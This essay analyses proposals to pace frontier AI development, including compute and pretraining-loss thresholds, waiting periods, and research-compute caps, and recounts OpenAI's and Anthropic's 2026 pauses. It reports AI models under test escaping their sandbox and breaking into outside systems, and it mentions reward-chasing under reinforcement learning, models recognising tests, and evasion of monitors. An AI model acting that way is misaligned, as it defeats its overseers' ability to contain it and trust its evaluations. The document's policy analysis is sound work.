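The simplest rule would be based on the compute used to train a model. In December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave reasons to doubt that such a rule would work. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains in capability than additional training compute has. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A rule that applied only above that figure would have missed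 most of them.

A fixed limit on training compute also becomes looser as algorithms improve. If algorithms became four times as efficient each year, a training run at the limit could achieve what would have taken four times as much compute one year earlier, or 16 times as much two years earlier. Regulators could lower the limit to compensate, but they would first have to measure the efficiency gains, which happen inside the companies.

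Kaplan was responding to a proposal from Pachocki at OpenAI, who wants companies to agree on common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Pretraining loss measures how well a network predicts text before any reinforcement learning, and a lower loss is better. It is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to each piece of text that came next. A network that always gave the right piece a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it one quarter would have a loss of 1.39.

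This rule would make further progress depend directly on human influence, unlike the thresholds in the safety frameworks. Loss is also related to monitoring, because it is another way to express perplexity, which OpenAI linked to reasoning that models don't write down. Loss also reflects gains in efficiency that a count of operations would not.

The weakness of loss as a measure is that companies can greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning without changing its loss. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index.

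| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capabilities index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi adds that loss also depends on the data and on how text is split into pieces, so regulators would find it hard to compare companies.

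Kaplan warns that a limit on loss might also push companies toward more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed task can teach a model to chase its score. Larger pretrained models may even be better behaved. On an automated measure of misalignment, where lower is better, Anthropic's models improved steadily with size, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that the larger models are also better at recognising tests, which makes those scores less reliable.

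Kaplan would instead combine capability scores after training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitors, estimates of how much AI speeds up research, and auditors inside the companies. This covers more of what matters but would be harder to turn into a rule. For example, if the capability scores stayed below their limit while models became much better at evading monitors, someone would still have to decide whether to stop.

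### Waiting before a model helps build the next one

Kaplan also wants companies to wait before using a new frontier model to develop its successor. A waiting period avoids some of the measurement problems, because everyone can agree on how many days have passed.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. In the meantime, Anthropic has adopted a rule that Amodei calls an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable.

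The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has discussed a much longer delay. Companies would have to wait at least nine months after training an AI before using it for AI research, according to annawang (2026) in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*.

These waits limit how many times a year one model can help build the next. The table shows the extreme case in which training itself takes no time.

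| Wait | Who proposes or uses it | Most successive generations in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Anthropic, voluntarily | 26 |
| 60 to 90 days | Amodei, as a legal requirement | 4 to 6 |
| Nine months | AI Futures Project | 1.3 |

Training today takes weeks or months, so a 14-day wait would hardly slow the cycle, though it might matter if AI made training very fast. A 60-day wait would cover the eight-week safety test in the earlier invented example, while a 14-day wait would cover only a quarter of it.

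In annawang's version of such a rule, the developer files a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor. Until a waiting period ends, the developer may use the model only for safety testing, but may continue training it. The period could start at ten days and rise to 90, since some faults appear only in long tasks or large groups of agents. annawang decided against blocking further training because developers would then submit fewer versions for testing and could save up improvements to apply all at once after the wait. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early, for example to counter a model that was already causing damage.

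Exemptions are the weak point of these thresholds. Anthropic's 14-day rule exempts alignment, security and safety work, and Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between that work and capabilities research. The line is often unclear, since an agent that makes training runs more reliable for a safety team also makes them more reliable for everyone else.

By contrast, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out that holding a finished model back from customers doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, because the company can go on building. If staff used the model for research in the meantime, a longer wait before release would widen the gap between the models outsiders can examine and the one shaping its successor.

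### Caps on research compute

Other proposals would limit the compute that companies spend on making models more capable. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Lifland and colleagues (2026) combine such a cap with a mandatory delay before a model may be used in AI research. Kaplan's objection to training compute as a yardstick doesn't rule out such limits. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because better algorithms come from experiments run on the same chips.

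In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) describe how outsiders might verify a cap. Companies would log every job in a database with its chip-hours, model, data and type of work, and the logs would be used to publish the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. In one of their examples, that share falls from 66% without pacing to 20% with it, and serving customers takes 51%. They argue that ordinary logs are not reliable enough because companies would have strong reasons to mislabel work, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

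A cap expressed as a share has another loophole. If a company cut its capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its compute but then built 3.3 times as many data centres, it would use as much compute for that research as before. A lasting limit would have to cap the amount of compute as well as the share.

### Requiring human approval

The oldest of these proposals sets no numerical threshold. In 2024, scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings, agreed that an AI system should need "explicit human approval and assistance" before it can copy or improve itself.

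That rule addresses human influence directly and specifies who decides. But a company could comply by having an employee approve every step without reading any of it. Bodkin and colleagues regard approval without understanding as meaningless, so they want to use comprehension audits as the gate. "Assistance" has also become easier to satisfy than was probably intended. A researcher who types a one-line request and leaves an agent to do a week's work has formally assisted.

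### Objections to pacing rules

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its advantage, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). A company with thousands of staff can handle audits and waiting periods more easily than a new competitor can, but a wait that applies only to frontier models burdens the leaders most. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to stay liable for harm even if they follow the rules, according to passages quoted in thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company trying to shield itself would be unlikely to ask for either.

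Other critics think the plan is too weak. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) favors pausing AI research as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown, since making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. They disagree more about how long it will take to make AI safe than about how to measure it.

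Agreement is also difficult because "pacing" is a vague term. Leicht (2026) argues in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what it means in practice, so opponents attack plans no one has proposed and supporters promise benefits that might not follow. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff about three different proposals the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

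Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) surveyed 25 AI researchers, and 14 of them ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. But Bodkin and colleagues report that researchers in the survey were sceptical that anyone could define effective red lines for it. One of them was the researcher who thought that concrete lines stop matching the underlying risk. The scores for GPT-4.5 and o3 illustrate this, because a precise limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model. The survey is small, so even if its sample were random, the share of all researchers who rank the risk that highly could be anywhere from about 35% to 75%.

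The survey's doubts apply less to rules about stopping after something has gone wrong. People can usually agree that a model broke out of its test environment, even if they disagree about how close it is to an intelligence explosion.

### OpenAI's pause in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped their restricted environment and broke into outside systems. On 20 July OpenAI shut down the service in which models ran code during training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions, and staff reviewed each type of work to decide whether it could resume.

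OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety. But OpenAI did not stop all research. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the reinforcement learning compute for models in the Astra class went to testing the new safeguards. CNA's *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* describes a pause in "much of its model development", which is broader than OpenAI's account.

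A second restriction followed on 7 August. Preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow work on the model until the right safeguards were in place. OpenAI moved Astra's work to more secure environments and began to monitor every use of the model that involved tools. On 18 August many jobs were still on hold, including the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run.

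An incident prompted the two-week pause, and a threshold set in advance prompted the later restriction on Astra. That threshold concerned cyberattacks, not automated research. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will act on a threshold even at some disadvantage to itself, but no company has yet publicly stopped work because AI was doing too much of its research.

OpenAI published what happened to its computing after 7 August. In the following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%, while those allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. The rise offset about 85% of the fall. These figures also reveal how the work was divided. If A is the original allocation to Astra-class models and B the allocation to all others, then

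0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

which makes B about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models therefore went from about 25% of this computing to about 11%, but the total fell by only around 2%.

OpenAI concluded that compute remains valuable under new controls and will be moved to other uses. Its staff were able to stop most work on one model within days, but this hardly reduced total research because researchers switched to models the restriction did not cover. What they learned from those models could still be used in the next frontier model.

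The 85% probably overstates how much progress OpenAI preserved. Researchers had presumably chosen Astra for its strengths, so experiments on other models were probably worth less. The figures also cover only one week and only the reinforcement learning that OpenAI analysed. Over a longer period, researchers might have found better uses for the chips, or run out of useful experiments on weaker models. Still, a government that wanted to slow research would have to limit a company's total research computing, as Dean and Larsen propose, or restrict every model above a certain level.

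People at OpenAI could still stop training in the summer of 2026, in the sense that training stopped when they gave the order. They also decided for themselves when to resume, and released GPT-6 Astra in September. Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. The pause had lasting effects. Monitoring now uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored, and OpenAI reports that staff effort on safety and alignment grew much faster after July.

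Anthropic did not follow with its own pause. It said its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

### Later delays

OpenAI held back another new model at the end of September because of internal safety concerns, as Expansión's *Queremos asegurarnos de que sea seguro* (2026) reported. This delayed the launch, but not necessarily the research behind it.

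Anthropic then put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reported the decision on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

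This is a more deliberate use of control than OpenAI's pause, since Anthropic acted before anything had gone wrong, but it is harder to verify. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see when training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. However, Anthropic's October filing to sell shares said that it had put off pretraining a new base model "for more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

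Even a real delay in pretraining may not slow Anthropic's research much. Kaplan's comparison shows how far models can improve through reinforcement learning on an unchanged base, and Anthropic's staff and agents can use the chips freed by the delay for that. Amodei's delay would be easier to assess if Anthropic published, as OpenAI did, how much computing each class of model used before and during the delay and how much of the freed capacity went to safety work.
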